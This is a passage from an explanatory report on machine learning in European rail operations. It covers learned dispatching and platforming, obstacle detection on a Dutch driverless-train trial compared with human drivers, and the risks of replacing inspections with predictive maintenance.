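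This was nearly twice as many arrivals as the comparison methods achieved. Some trains did not arrive, partly because each simulation ended after a fixed time. The comparison methods were written rules of thumb and an earlier learned controller, and none was a full mathematical optimiser. With only seven or ten trains, one of the rules of thumb got the most trains to their destinations. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning often does worse than conventional planning methods.

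Learning looks more useful when it narrows the search for an optimiser. Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming*, studied disruptions in a real station area. Their models predict which of the timetable's usual routes will still be suitable after a disruption, and the software fixes those routes before the optimiser plans the rest. If a wrong prediction leaves the optimiser with no workable plan, the software releases some of the fixed routes.

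With three minutes to plan, this method beat the full optimiser in 56.7% of all cases and 77.4% of the hard ones. Whether a workable plan remained depended more on which routes the models got wrong than on how many. A model with high overall accuracy could therefore still make a few errors that leave no workable plan.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System* describes a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that would largely automate dispatching. Deutsche Bahn plans to use it first on Stuttgart's main S-Bahn line from 2029, alongside digital interlocking, ETCS level 2 and automatic train operation (ATO) under a driver's supervision. If the system issues instructions without a dispatcher's approval, it will be a learned controller in a closed loop, but interlocking and ETCS will still limit what it can do.

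### Why a driverless train has to see

Automatic train protection (ATP) can't detect a car stuck on a level crossing or a person on the track. Most driverless metros use barriers to keep people off the line. Main lines are usually too open for that, so a driverless train there needs a way to detect obstacles.

Cameras give detailed images but don't measure distance directly unless two work as a stereo pair. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses over a range of 250 to 500 metres, according to *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025). Two German test trains also carry radar, infrared cameras and ultrasonic sensors, as described in Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain environment sensor system*.

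The Dutch railway NS and the train maker CAF tried out a driverless train between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, report 49 runs totalling 392 km, with a safety driver on board and no passengers. The system worked like this:

1. A neural network searched the camera images for people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops.
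2. Other software estimated how far away each object was and whether it was on or near the track.
3. If an object was on the track or within half a metre of it, written rules set a stopping point in front of it. If it was up to 1.5 metres from the track, they only lowered the speed limit.
4. ATO calculated a braking curve from these limits and the signals, and used whichever stopping point was closer. If an object came within 15 metres, the system could also apply the brakes directly.

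The network's output could therefore make the train stop earlier than the signals required, but not later. The dangerous error was a missed detection, because no other equipment on the train monitored the track for people.

### Detection range, stopping distance and human drivers

The Dutch team measured detection range from a stationary train in daylight, using a mannequin in a reflective vest to represent a person. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects results for human drivers, including the German field experiments in the table.

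| Object | Detected by | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequin in reflective vest, day | Stereo camera | 50 m |
| Mannequin in reflective vest, day | Lidar and cameras | 70 m |
| Train or buffer stop, day | Stereo camera | 70 m |
| Train or buffer stop, day | Lidar and cameras | 90 m |
| Person in safety jacket, day | Human driver | 400 m |
| Person without safety jacket, day | Human driver | 240 m |
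| Person with or without safety jacket, night | Human driver | Less than 60 m |

The comparison slightly favours human drivers, because the system's figures are distances at which it detected objects consistently, while the human figures are typical values that drivers often fall short of. But the daytime gap is too large to be explained by this difference in measurement. Human drivers lose most of their advantage at night, though the Dutch trial didn't test the system in the dark.

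Braakman and colleagues calculate that the train needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h and 247 metres from 80 km/h, the highest speed in the trial. If the train were travelling at 80 km/h when the stereo camera first detected a person 50 metres ahead, it would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached the person. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h on the open line. An average run of 8 km would then take at least 16 minutes instead of 12.

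Freight trains need even more distance. According to CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a 2,000-tonne train needs about 700 metres to stop from 80 km/h. Trackside detectors could help by covering curves and level crossings where a train's own sensors can't detect obstacles in time.

Test staff reported no missed obstacles during the runs, but most of the obstacles were buffer stops and other trains, which the train approached at about 20 km/h in good weather. In a separate check on 600 recorded images, the network missed some distant objects and some in crowded scenes. It also wasn't trained to recognise fallen trees or rocks, although human drivers often see these late too. In Japanese accident records, drivers detected fallen trees at a median distance of 60 metres.

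Most false alarms involved people standing safely behind the line on a platform, or trains on the next track in a curve. Braakman and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate. Even one needless stop in 392 km would be too many for normal service, because a train that covers 1,000 km a day would then make two or three needless stops daily.

Human drivers, too, often can't avoid a collision even when they see the obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an unnamed European region, which found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. A detector could match drivers on this measure and still fail to prevent most collisions, because many obstacles appear too close for any train to stop.

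European rules allow a railway seeking approval for a new system to argue that it is safe by comparing it with an existing one that does a similar job. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as the comparison. This might be easier for a camera system than proving a SIL 4 failure rate, but nobody has agreed what performance to require.

To help set a target, they published 711 measurements of drivers' reactions in simulators. The drivers only had to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, and new cubes appeared every few minutes. They were probably more alert than drivers on a quiet line, where an obstacle may not appear for months. A target based on these results could therefore be stricter than ordinary human performance.

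Suppliers also lack training data. *Release of the Open Data Set* (Europe's Rail, 2026) notes a shortage of open, standardised data on rare, dangerous events. ProRail (2023), which manages the Dutch tracks, said of an earlier trial that the project had one locomotive to collect images, while Tesla could use thousands of cars.

AŽD Praha demonstrated an autonomous passenger train called EDITA on a 24 km Czech test line in September 2025, according to Europe's Rail. Railway Gazette reported plans to test obstacle detection on Berlin S-Bahn trains in regular service, using a system that decides whether to warn the driver or brake. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* describes the company's tests in daily service as a way to collect data and improve the sensors, which suggests that drivers are still responsible for spotting obstacles.

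### When a prediction replaces an inspection

Maintenance software monitors parts for changes that can come before a failure. For example, the motor that moves a set of points (the movable rails that send a train onto another track) may draw more power as friction increases. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes between an anomaly, where the equipment behaves unusually but stays within its limits, and a failure, where it goes outside them. Its software also shows how certain each prediction is, so staff can decide which uncertain cases to check by hand.

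Deutsche Bahn uses similar methods on its trains. As a train passes under a bridge fitted with cameras, software searches the images for damage. The company reports that this cuts roof inspections on its high-speed trains from several hours to a few minutes, but gives no figures for missed damage or false alarms. It is also testing software that forecasts when wheelsets will need maintenance.

Such predictions can't steer or brake a train. But Deutsche Bahn also writes that maintenance staff no longer have to walk around trains looking for damage, because the software alerts them to it. If the software misses a defect, there may be no staff inspection to catch it.

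Cutting inspections because software detects most faults could increase risk, even if the software is usually right. Suppose ten hidden faults develop each year in a group of machines, and staff inspect every machine once a month. Each fault goes unnoticed for half a month on average, a total of five months a year. If software catches nine of the ten faults immediately and the railway cuts inspections to one a year, the remaining fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the total rises from five months to six.

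In this example, the software would have to catch about 92% of faults to match the old inspections, assuming inspectors find every fault. If the missed faults are of one type, such as a crack that was rare in the training data, many trains could have the same undetected defect.

The danger of a missed fault depends on what other protection exists. If points fail to move fully, interlocking normally keeps the signal at red, so the main result is delay. A cracked wheel may have no such backup. Before reducing inspections, a railway could run the software alongside them for several years and record the defects that only the inspectors found.

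### From advice to control of the brakes

The table ranks these uses by how much authority the learned component has.

| Use | Authority | What can still stop a mistake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed hints in ADA-PMB | Helps an optimiser that advises staff | Solver's constraints, staff and interlocking | In use |
| KI Dispo | Advises | Dispatcher, signaller and interlocking | Apparently in use on the S-Bahn |
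| Damage detection and fault prediction | Advises | Inspections, if they continue | In use and in tests |
| Stuttgart's planned traffic management | Would act within a protection layer | Interlocking and ETCS | Planned from 2029 |
| Obstacle detection on the Dutch train | Part of the protection layer | Safety driver | Trial without passengers |

None of the projects described here has given a learned component sole responsibility for a safety-critical function in passenger service. The evidence is mainly the railways' own accounts of who makes each decision. Braakman and colleagues also state that the Dutch system is not ready for normal operation. A less publicised exception could exist, but certification rules make one unlikely on European main lines.

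Maintenance is the most likely exception, because a railway could come to depend on a model's predictions without classifying the model as safety equipment. The only sign of this might be a longer interval between inspections.
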